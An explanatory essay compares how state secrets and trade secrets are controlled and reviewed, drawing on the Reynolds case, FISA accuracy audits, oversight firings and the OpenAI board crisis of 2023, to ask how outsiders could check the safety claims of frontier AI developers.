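# Trade secrets versus state secrets in holding AI developers accountable

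## How government secrets and company secrets are kept and who may look behind them

A state secret is information that a government withholds because disclosure would harm national security, usually under a formal classification system. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. The two belong to different areas of law, but they have begun to overlap because the few private companies that now train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier developers, make decisions that the public would normally expect a government to make or at least supervise. For example, they decide whether a model that might help an amateur build a biological weapon is safe enough to sell, and whether to build a stronger one.

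When a developer defends such a decision, outsiders often cannot see part of the defense. The company may say that its tests came out well but that the details would help attackers, or that a rival is close behind but that it cannot reveal how it knows. These statements can be true, but a company with weak tests or an imaginary rival could say the same things, and an outsider who hears only the statement cannot tell whether it is true. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said that companies share or withhold information about the pace of AI progress at their own discretion and in whatever format suits them. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

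Governments have made the same kind of claim for much longer and have built up rules about who may make it and who may check it.

### How a state secret works

In the United States, most of these rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). Only the president, the vice president, agency heads, and officials authorized in writing can create a state secret under it. These officials must take yearly training, which covers the danger of classifying too much, and normally lose the power if they skip it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage a leak could do. The expected damage determines whether the information is classified as Confidential, Secret, or Top Secret. The document then carries a brief reason,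 a release date, and the name or identifier of the person who made the decision, so that someone can later ask that person why.

The order applies only to information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls. It does not cover a company's information about a model trained with its own money on its own computers, however dangerous the model, unless the government gains control of that information. Nuclear weapons data is covered separately by the Atomic Energy Act. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition.

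Even a high-ranking official needs a security clearance to read a classified document. A clearance is the government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information. The official must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep specified information confidential, and have a need to know, which means that her job requires the information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on Chinese submarines may not see the file on an informant in Tehran. This rule keeps each leak small, but it also limits how many people could notice that something has gone wrong.

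Government secrecy is supposed to expire. The official who classifies a document sets a date or event for its release. If she cannot choose an earlier date, the default is ten years, which she may extend to 25. Records of lasting historical value open automatically after 25 years, although agencies can withhold specific material for 50 or 75 years. The identities of human sources and the key designs of weapons of mass destruction get the longest protection.

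Congress has passed several statutes that punish particular acts, but none that covers every leak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). An official who knowingly removes classified papers to keep them somewhere unauthorized faces up to five years in prison. Unlawfully collecting, keeping or passing on national defense information carries up to ten years. Passing it to a foreign government's agent can bring life in prison or, in some circumstances, death. The government can also enforce non-disclosure agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court let it take a former CIA employee's profits from a book he had not submitted for review, although the agency accepted that the book contained no classified information.

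Several bodies can review what the government classifies. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, inspects agencies and can require them to release what they have wrongly classified. Anyone with authorized access who thinks a document should not be classified may challenge its classification and appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. Inspectors general assess how their own agencies classify information. The intelligence committees of Congress can vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full chamber may decide. Judges can review whether an agency properly classified a document requested under the Freedom of Information Act, but the state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security.

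These checks work less well in practice than on paper. As of early 2023, the Congressional Research Service could find only one case in which the House had invoked its procedure for publishing secrets. It concerned a 2018 memorandum on surveillance, which President Trump declassified before the full House had to vote. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper blames decades of needless secrecy on the near-total reliance on executive orders. Government-wide counts end in 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone repeats an existing secret in a new document. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data was so poor.

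Most of this system does not constrain the president. He can overrule the appeals panel, and the order gives nobody a right to sue. In July 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the president's remark about Pulte, one of his appointees, and a former official's warning that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits and get people killed. A company that copied the American system exactly would inherit these weaknesses.

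### How a trade secret works

Nobody stamps a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information qualifies if it passes a two-part test:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

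A training recipe, the steps a developer follows to turn raw data into a finished model, can be a trade secret. A company has probably taken reasonable measures to protect the recipe if it keeps it in a restricted folder, logs who opens it and has every engineer sign a non-disclosure agreement. The recipe also has value if a rival could use it to save months of work. Once both conditions are met, the company can treat the recipe as a trade secret without anyone's permission.

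Patents, copyrights and trademarks generally require registration, according to Nolo's *Trade Secret Basics FAQ*. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Ray, Loy and colleagues, 2026) explains that an inventor who wants a patent must apply to a government office and let it publish the invention, and that the monopoly ends 20 years after filing. A trade secret requires no filing and lasts for as long as the information stays secret and valuable, possibly forever. A court decides whether the information qualifies only after someone is accused of taking it, and until then "trade secret" is the company's own label. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction that judges on the West Coast can read to juries, lists much the same elements as the statute.

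Toner lists what an AI company might label a trade secret: the trained models themselves, whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) probably fill a file of several terabytes; "algorithmic secrets", the know-how about design and training, which may fit into a single sentence; training data; and chip designs. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, John Villasenor (2025), a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, adds what a company learns in testing about how to improve a system, and its plans for bringing a product to market. These additions come close to the material on which a company bases a release decision. A test result that shows only that a model is dangerous might well not qualify as a trade secret, since it is hard to see how a competitor would profit from it, but nobody outside the company is in a position to raise that objection.

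Trade secret law protects the owner only against improper means, such as theft, bribery, spying and breach of a duty of secrecy. A rival may legally take the product apart to see how it works, or come up with the same idea independently. Villasenor stresses that engineers may use their general skill and experience in a new job, provided they don't take their former employer's algorithms with them.

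An owner whose trade secret is stolen can sue under state law or, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, under federal law. Under the U.S. Code, the owner must file the federal suit within three years, and a court can add up to double the ordinary damages if the taking was willful and malicious. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* puts the maximum fine for an organization at $5 million or more for theft and $10 million or more for economic espionage, which is theft that benefits a foreign government.

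Day to day, contracts probably do more than any of these statutes to keep company information secret. A non-disclosure agreement can cover whatever the parties write into it, including information no competitor would pay for, within the limits of employment and whistleblower law. A company can ask for one from an employee, a supplier or an outside reviewer, meaning a person or body independent of the developer that receives non-public information to check its claims. Governments also use these agreements. However, when one covers a classified document, an official must already have been able to describe some damage to the nation that disclosure would cause, whereas a company can ask for secrecy simply because it prefers it.

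### The two side by side

| | State secret | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority | The company; a court tests the claim only in a dispute |
| **Who may look** | People with a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know; also congressional committees, inspectors general and sometimes judges | Anyone the company admits, usually under a non-disclosure agreement; courts and regulators where a law gives them access |
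| **Who appoints the overseers** | Voters elect Congress; the president chooses judges with the Senate's consent; the executive branch picks its own classification watchdogs | The company's owners, board or managers, unless a law provides for someone else |
| **What the keeper gains from secrecy** | Protection from foreign adversaries, and sometimes relief from embarrassment, which the rules forbid as a motive | A lead over competitors, which the law requires, and sometimes relief from embarrassment |
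| **When it ends** | On a set date, usually within 10 to 25 years, with exceptions | When the information gets out or loses its value |
| **What a breach costs** | Clearance and job; up to ten years in prison for many leaks; life or death for passing secrets to a foreign government | Job, damages and court orders; criminal prosecution for theft |

State secrets and trade secrets are most nearly opposites in how the law treats competition. An American official may not classify a document to restrain competition, while a company has a trade secret only if secrecy gives it some advantage over others who could use the information. Keeping such secrets is not dishonest, and a business that gave away its methods would not last long. But a developer that declines to explain a decision often profits from declining, whatever other reasons it may have.

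Neither system does much to punish excessive secrecy. The executive order allows sanctions, from reprimand to removal, against officials who wrongly classify information, but Harper, in the piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, still sees a need for financial penalties against the leaders of agencies that do so habitually. The closest equivalent in trade-secret law is a provision of the U.S. Code under which a company that sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees. That provision does not penalize a company that refuses to answer a question but never sues.

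### Whether AI companies resemble national-security bodies

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks the resemblance is close. He compares the leading developers to private nuclear facilities and says foreign intelligence services already treat them as strategic targets. He cites a report of attacks costing under $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. Arnold would leave low-risk models alone, but for the most dangerous ones he wants government-audited data centers, clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

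AI companies' secrets do get stolen. According to Toner, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 the US government won its first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act, against Linwei Ding, who had copied large volumes of confidential files while working at Google. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently to train their own models on the answers. This practice, called distillation, breached the terms of service, but it cannot fully copy a model. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warns against assuming that their progress comes only from theft.

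Technologies this strategically important used to come from the government and firms closely tied to it, Toner notes, but frontier AI comes from private companies, and neither Congress nor the executive branch sees much of the work. In House subcommittee testimony that CSET published in May 2025, Toner argued that, given the stakes, the government has a critical security interest both in protecting these companies' trade secrets and in monitoring what they build. Arnold covers protection in much more detail than monitoring. The plan for high-risk models specifies guards and vetting, but it names no body to hear complaints that a secret was hiding a mistake. A developer that adopted government-style security without government-style outside oversight would be harder to hold to account than it is today.

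The case against comparing company secrets with government secrets starts with the companies' lack of a public mandate. In *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Anne Neuberger discusses Anthropic's attempt to restrict how the Pentagon used its models. Neuberger, who became the National Security Agency's first chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, argues that Congress and the courts should decide which uses of AI are acceptable because a company has "zero accountability for protecting the nation".

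That argument concerns the use of AI rather than secrecy, but it carries over. An intelligence agency that asks for patience has a legal mission and ultimately answers to people whom voters can remove, while a developer answers to customers and investors. Neuberger, whose views CNAS published, also wants the agencies themselves to reveal enough that an informed citizen who reads the public record would believe they respect constitutional protections. It is hard to see why a company without a public mandate should have to reveal less.

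A developer could answer that it also has less power than a government, since it cannot jail or wiretap anyone and customers who distrust it can go elsewhere. This is a fair answer to customers, but a weak one to people who never bought the product and would still suffer if somebody used it to attack a hospital or a power grid.

US policy now falls between company secrecy and state secrecy. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order also tells agencies to set up a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber capabilities. Some facts about privately owned models may therefore become state secrets, protected by security clearances and criminal penalties, but companies still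 decide whether to hand over a model.

### What forced disclosure could give away

If outsiders cannot check a claim, the obvious remedy is to make the company publish the evidence. Villasenor gives the best reasons for caution. An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, would have had companies report how they protected the weights of certain large models, and where their big computing clusters stood. Villasenor argues that a government database of such reports would at once have become a prime target for foreign hackers, who could have used it as a guide for breaking into the companies. The worry has a precedent, since hackers had already taken the records of 21.5 million people from US government computers by 2015. Villasenor also objects to rules that make companies reveal the inner workings of a system before anyone has found a fault in it, because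 competitors who spent nothing on the research would read the answers too. (xAI has gone to court against California with the further argument that a trade secret is property which the Constitution protects.)

The objection is strong against the rule Villasenor had in mind. Nobody outside government needs details of a company's defenses to judge whether its model is safe. Toner lists mostly other information that outsiders do need: results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals a developer trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, how much of its research AI already does, and reports from whistleblowers. Toner sees little overlap between this list and the trade secrets worth stealing. David Levine reaches a compatible view from the legal side in *Trade Secrets with Secrets*. Disclosing the formula of a fracking fluid gives the formula away,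 but disclosing trade-secret information about an AI system does not necessarily reveal how the system works inside, so partial openness is possible.

The overlap is probably larger than Toner allows. A figure for how much of a company's research its own models now perform would interest every competitor, and a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack would interest attackers. Toner concedes that some information should not be public, and would send it to the government or an independent auditor instead. She adds that spies can already reach commercially sensitive files on company computers, so the risk of sharing those files should be compared with that existing risk, not with perfect safety. This helps her case only if whoever receives the files guards them about as well as the company does. Villasenor's doubts still apply to a government database.

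Neither Villasenor nor Toner thinks secrecy should rule out outside scrutiny. Villasenor insists that companies must not use trade secrets to escape liability, and points to the protective order, a court order that limits who may see confidential material produced in a lawsuit. Under such an order, outside experts can read a defendant's source code without the code losing its trade secret status. Toner suggests an auditor who works on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Both arrangements let an outsider see the evidence without making it public. However, a judge can compel a company to open its files, while an auditor with only a contract sees what the company has agreed to show.

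## United States v. Reynolds and the checks on state secrets

A judge has less power to make the government open its files than to make a company do so, and the reason goes back to a plane crash. On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment with four civilian observers aboard. An engine caught fire in flight, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the civilians.

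The civilians' widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that makes the US government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be. To win, they had to show negligence. They asked for the Air Force's report on its investigation of the crash and the statements of the three surviving crew members during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can compel each side to hand over documents and testimony.

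### How the Air Force kept the report

In *The State Secrets Privilege*, Louis Fisher (2007), a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, traces how the government's reasons for withholding the documents changed. The government first cited rules that kept accident reports inside the Air Force, without mentioning military secrets. Judge William Kirkpatrick rejected that argument and ordered the government to hand over the documents. The Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, then submitted a formal claim of privilege, which said that the plane and crew had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's top lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that was not classified.

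Kirkpatrick then narrowed his request and told the Air Force to show him the documents so that he could decide whether they contained secrets. Fisher recounts an earlier review of this kind in a 1949 case about a Navy crash on Long Island, in which the judge read the investigators' report, saw no military secret in it and let the plaintiff have it.

The Air Force still refused. Kirkpatrick treated the government's negligence as proved, a normal penalty for withholding evidence, and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 1951 and warned that the government was a small step away from claiming a right to hide records merely because they might embarrass officials.

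### The 1953 ruling

The government won in the end. In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), six justices against three accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion is still the main authority on the state secrets privilege, and it sets out a procedure:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim, after considering the matter personally. A private party can neither claim the privilege nor waive it.
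2. The judge decides whether the circumstances justify the claim. If they show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret, the judge should accept the claim and not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in chambers.
3. How hard the judge probes depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to override the privilege.

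Vinson thought the widows' need was weak because they had not taken up Harmon's offer to let them question the survivors. He saw a danger in disclosure because the country was rearming, the plane had been testing secret electronics, and the crash report might well mention them.

The opinion also warns that control over evidence must not pass to "the caprice of executive officers". Fisher objects that a judge who may not see the document cannot tell caprice from good reason, because the only evidence left is the officials' own word. This objection is hard to answer on these facts. The Air Force's own clerks could handle the report, and judicial review would have added one federal judge to its readers, though every extra reader does make a secret less safe.

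The widows' lawyers apparently did question the survivors afterwards. Then they settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what Kirkpatrick had awarded.

### What the report contained

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died in the crash. In February 2000 she searched online for "B-29" and "accident" and found a hobbyist who sold declassified military accident reports. She read the report on her father's crash, expecting to find secrets. According to Fisher, it mentioned "secret equipment", which newspapers had reported the day after the crash, but gave no details.

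The report did contain much that was awkward for the Air Force. The engines had no heat shields, and nobody had briefed the civilians on how to use their parachutes or get out of the plane. The Wikipedia entry *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft was "not considered safe for flight" because the Air Force had not complied with two technical orders. The report also contradicted one of the government's written answers in the lawsuit. The widows had asked whether anyone had prescribed changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating and fire, and the government had answered no.

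The families went back to court with a complaint, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in which they called the documents "admissions of negligence on the part of the Air Force". The Supreme Court rejected their request in 2003 without explanation, so they started again in the lower courts. They accused the government of defrauding the courts in the 1950s and asked for the rest of the original award, which, with half a century of interest, came to more than $1 million.

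The families lost again in the Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States* (2005). The judges considered whether the families had described a fraud serious enough to reopen a case that had ended fifty years earlier, not whether the report had deserved protection. Reopening the case required an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, aimed at the court, that actually deceived it. Because the families were in effect accusing Finletter and Harmon of perjury, their suit would fail if the two men's sworn statements could reasonably be read as true.

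That depended on what "its" meant in Finletter's objection to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took it to mean the secret equipment, about which the report revealed almost nothing. The government took it to mean the airplane. On that reading, the objection clearly covered a report on failing engines, and Finletter had told the truth. The judges found the government's reading more natural and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way when the case was before the Supreme Court.

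### Two readings of the same report

The government's fullest defense is the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in 2006 when the families asked the Supreme Court to review *Herring*. The accident report named the squadron that ran the project and disclosed that the work required planes able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The department argued that these details could have led a foreign power toward Banshee, a project to build a pilotless guided missile. The report also described the B-29's mechanical problems and their remedies, which an enemy might have found useful. The department denied that anyone had invented a secret to win a test case, because in its 1950s brief the government had spent only a few pages on military secrets and had argued mainly for a much broader claim.

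Fisher thinks the courts were fooled. In that same brief, the government had told the justices that the report was privileged "to the extent" that it revealed military secrets, but by Fisher's reading it revealed none. He thinks the government had an obvious motive for withholding the report, because it exposed negligence.

The government's reading supports redaction, the removal of chosen passages before a document is released, but not withholding every page. The appeals judges observed that nobody can now say with certainty which details would have interested a Soviet spy, and the district judge in *Herring* thought the engine details could have compromised national security. But Kirkpatrick could have blacked out the squadron's name and the altitude and given the widows the passage about the parachutes. The department also argued both that the plane's engine troubles were sensitive and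 that the widows could have proved their case by asking the survivors about them. Both can be true only if someone separates the sensitive facts from the harmless ones, as Kirkpatrick had asked to do.

Harmon had also argued that airmen would be less willing to admit mistakes to investigators if their statements could turn up in a lawsuit. The Supreme Court recognized a privilege for such statements in 1984. This argument for secrecy gets less attention, but it is a serious one. Because it has nothing to do with foreign enemies, any company that investigates its own accidents could make it too.

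### From one report to whole lawsuits

In Senate testimony, Fisher (2008) said that the government no longer used the privilege only to withhold particular documents, as in *Reynolds*, but also to stop challenges to entire national security programs. Trenga (2018) writes that a successful claim typically ends the case regardless of its merits. In 2006, for example, a court dismissed the suit of Khaled El-Masri, who said that the CIA had illegally detained him and that he had been tortured. Under a separate rule, which *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces to an 1876 decision, courts cannot hear a suit at all if its very subject is a state secret and hearing it would inevitably reveal that secret.

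The government can also use the privilege in a lawsuit against a private company. When customers sued AT&T over the National Security Agency's eavesdropping, government lawyers argued that whether such companies were cooperating was itself a secret of the highest order. AT&T could not have claimed the privilege itself, and neither could an AI developer whose customers sued it over a harmful model. Trade secrets get much weaker protection in court than state secrets, so a developer that refused to show a judge its test results would risk the penalty that Kirkpatrick imposed on the Air Force, unless the government stepped in.

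### The checks built since the 1970s

In the mid-1970s Congress investigated the intelligence agencies and learned that they had spied on American citizens and plotted to kill foreign leaders. Over the next few years Congress created most of the present system that lets outsiders read government secrets.

**Intelligence committees.** The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House in 1977. The executive branch must keep both informed of intelligence activities, including the president's written findings authorizing covert action. Members may see classified material because they were elected, so an agency cannot exclude a member by denying a clearance. The committees can issue subpoenas, question officials in closed sessions and write the bills that authorize the agencies' budgets. They cannot order an operation to stop, and they have almost never used their power to publish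 a secret.

**The surveillance court.** A 1978 law, which Congress extended to physical searches in 1994, requires the FBI to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it wiretaps or searches someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. This check is stronger on paper than a committee's because the judges can refuse. They must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and an order against an American lasts at most 90 days, after which the FBI must ask again. But the judges normally hear only from the government, and unlike the target of an ordinary criminal wiretap, who may get to challenge it later, the target of one of these orders generally never does.

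**Inspectors general** work inside agencies and have a legal right to their records. A 1978 law and later additions to it created most of these positions. Inspectors general investigate, take complaints from employees, and report to the agency's head and to Congress, but they can't order anyone to act. Much of what they write becomes public.

In 1974 Congress let judges read classified documents in private when an agency refuses a Freedom of Information Act request for them. Under a 1980 law, the judge in a criminal trial reads the secret evidence and may let prosecutors give the defense a summary instead. If no summary would be fair, the government may have to drop the charge. A plaintiff like the widows has no such leverage. Vinson reasoned that the government must see justice done when it prosecutes someone, but that when it is sued, it has consented to the suit on its own terms.

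### Counting the errors in 29 applications

A judge who hears only one side depends on that side to get its facts right. In 2000 the surveillance court complained about errors in 75 FBI applications, and the next year the bureau adopted the Woods Procedures in response. An agent who wants a wiretap must keep a file with a document supporting every fact in the application. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form to confirm it. The FBI requires applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

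Almost twenty years later, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, tested whether agents were following these rules. Horowitz had just found serious errors in each of four applications to monitor one American, and wanted to know whether the problem was wider. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) gives the early results. Auditors visited eight field offices, picked 29 of the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted over five years, and compared each statement of fact with the supporting file.

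The FBI could not find the files for four applications, and it did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and a high of around 65.

The FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department had already been running their own accuracy checks. Reports from the same eight offices on 42 applications listed about 390 problems in 39 of them, even though the offices had known in advance which applications the reviewers would pick. FBI headquarters tracked its own lawyers' reports only to make sure that each office had done its reviews, and had not looked for patterns in the results.

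The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final count. After the memorandum, the department told the surveillance court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It judged four of them material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision, but maintained that none had undermined the grounds for surveillance. In one of the four, the FBI had told the court that a target voiced support for an organization but left out evidence that the target did so to provoke the police. In a less serious error, agents gave the wrong continent for a target's trip. Proof for another 209 statements was missing from the file but was found elsewhere. Of the files for more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

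These numbers do not show that the FBI was watching the wrong people. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment, not at random, so nobody can project the error rate onto the rest. They checked paperwork and did not look for facts that agents had left out, which may be the more dangerous kind of mistake. The Justice Department, whose lawyers had submitted the applications, decided which errors were material.

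Even so, the surveillance court had approved all 29 applications. Its judges could refuse applications but did not have the files, which were needed to find the mistakes. The auditors could count errors and missing files because the FBI required a supporting document for every fact. If an AI company keeps no comparable record of the evidence for its safety claims, even an auditor with full access will have trouble telling a false claim from a poorly documented one.

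The FBI and the department accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations and had done enough to close five by the time the audit came out.

### Who can fire the overseers

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

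Also in January 2025, Trump removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how counterterrorism programs affect Americans' rights. The board has five seats, and the Senate confirms its members for six-year terms. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Trump fired three Democrats and that two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The firings left one Republican, too few members for the board to conduct official business, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

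Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025, reasoning that a president with unlimited power to fire the board's members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. But the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order while it considered whether Congress had placed any limit on the president's power to remove them. MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025) reports that the full court declined in July to revisit the suspension. The dispute was evidently still open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board.

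The suit's chances have probably worsened since it began. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) analyzes the decision. The Court struck down a protection written into the statute, so a board whose protection is in dispute has a harder case to make.

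The president cannot fire judges or members of Congress, so their access is more secure, but they depend on the executive branch for much of what they know. If an inspector general stops investigating, for example, the surveillance court again relies on what the FBI sends it.

### What an outside reader can and cannot do

A judge or a committee member has a right to see a state secret and does not work for the official who keeps it. An inspector general has the same right but, as the firings showed, less independence. Few people have both a right to see an AI company's files and independence from the company until someone sues it or a legislature passes a law.

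Even so, an overseer who has both may learn something alarming and be unable to tell anyone. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a senator on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what he meant. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Until then, citizens had to decide how far to trust Wyden without seeing his evidence, which was only slightly better than having to trust the agency.

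Kirkpatrick's approach avoided some of this. He asked the Air Force only to let one neutral person read the report, not to publish it, and when it refused, he stopped giving it the benefit of the doubt. Turning that into a $225,000 judgment required the power of the state, but a customer or an insurer needs no legal authority to respond the same way to a company that will not show its evidence even to a reader who has promised to keep it secret.

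## OpenAI's board in 2023 and overseers a company appoints for itself

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired their chief executive, Sam Altman, after deciding they could no longer rely on what he told them. A customer or insurer who loses trust in a company can only stop doing business with it, but directors can fire its chief executive. Five days later OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

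On paper, these directors were unusually independent. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. According to OpenAI (2023), most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity.

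### Five days in November

The board announced Altman's removal on Friday, November 17. The four directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, whose 2026 Senate testimony dealt with what AI companies choose to share. The only reason they gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered them in doing their job, and they gave no example.

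Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest. Fortune (2023) reported that Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, so they had apparently not shown him their case.

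More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter telling the board to resign and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too. On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* attributes his return to this staff revolt and to pressure from powerful backers, including Microsoft.

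The directors were withholding complaints about Altman's honesty, which no competitor could have used to build a better model, so trade-secret law had little to do with their silence. They may have had good reasons, such as protecting the executives who had complained. But employees and investors heard only the directors' conclusion, and they had known Altman far longer than they had known the directors.

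### A review with a published summary

Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of what had happened. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) announced that the two had chosen the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. When the lawyers finished in March 2024, the company released a summary but not their report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

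OpenAI's published summary is a few paragraphs long. The lawyers found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

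The lawyers also concluded that the November statement had accurately described the board's reasons. That finding concerns what the directors believed and leaves open whether Altman had misled them, and about what. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and after the review they recommended endorsing his return. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Still, readers of the summary were in roughly the same position as the Supreme Court in *Reynolds*, because they had one side's conclusion but not the file behind it.

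### How a lawsuit opened the files

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, first sued the company in February 2024. He had put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so he had commercial reasons to want OpenAI's files.

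In discovery, each side of a lawsuit asks the other for documents that bear on the claims, and a judge settles any objections the lawyers cannot resolve. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing, as MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Hixson did so because the information was "relevant" to Musk's claims. Hixson did not have to decide whether the public ought to know it. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in a deposition, and Sutskever sat for one in October 2025.

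A protective order usually keeps what a company hands over in a lawsuit from going straight to the public. The lawyers typically draft the order together and a judge signs it. The order in *Nicholas Alley v. Anduril Industries, Inc. et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, for example, is meant for "confidential, proprietary, or private information" that may need protection from disclosure and from use outside the lawsuit. Each side marks its sensitive pages, and the marking determines who may read them. Violating a protective order means disobeying a judge, unlike breaking a non-disclosure agreement, which risks a suit for damages.

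These orders can keep files away from the people best able to interpret them. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a copyright suit by artists against AI image companies, a judge upheld a ruling barring the artists' academic expert, Dr. Zhao, from seeing highly confidential material, because Zhao had released tools meant to disrupt the companies' products. An AI company could make the same objection to many safety researchers, whose work often consists of breaking its models.

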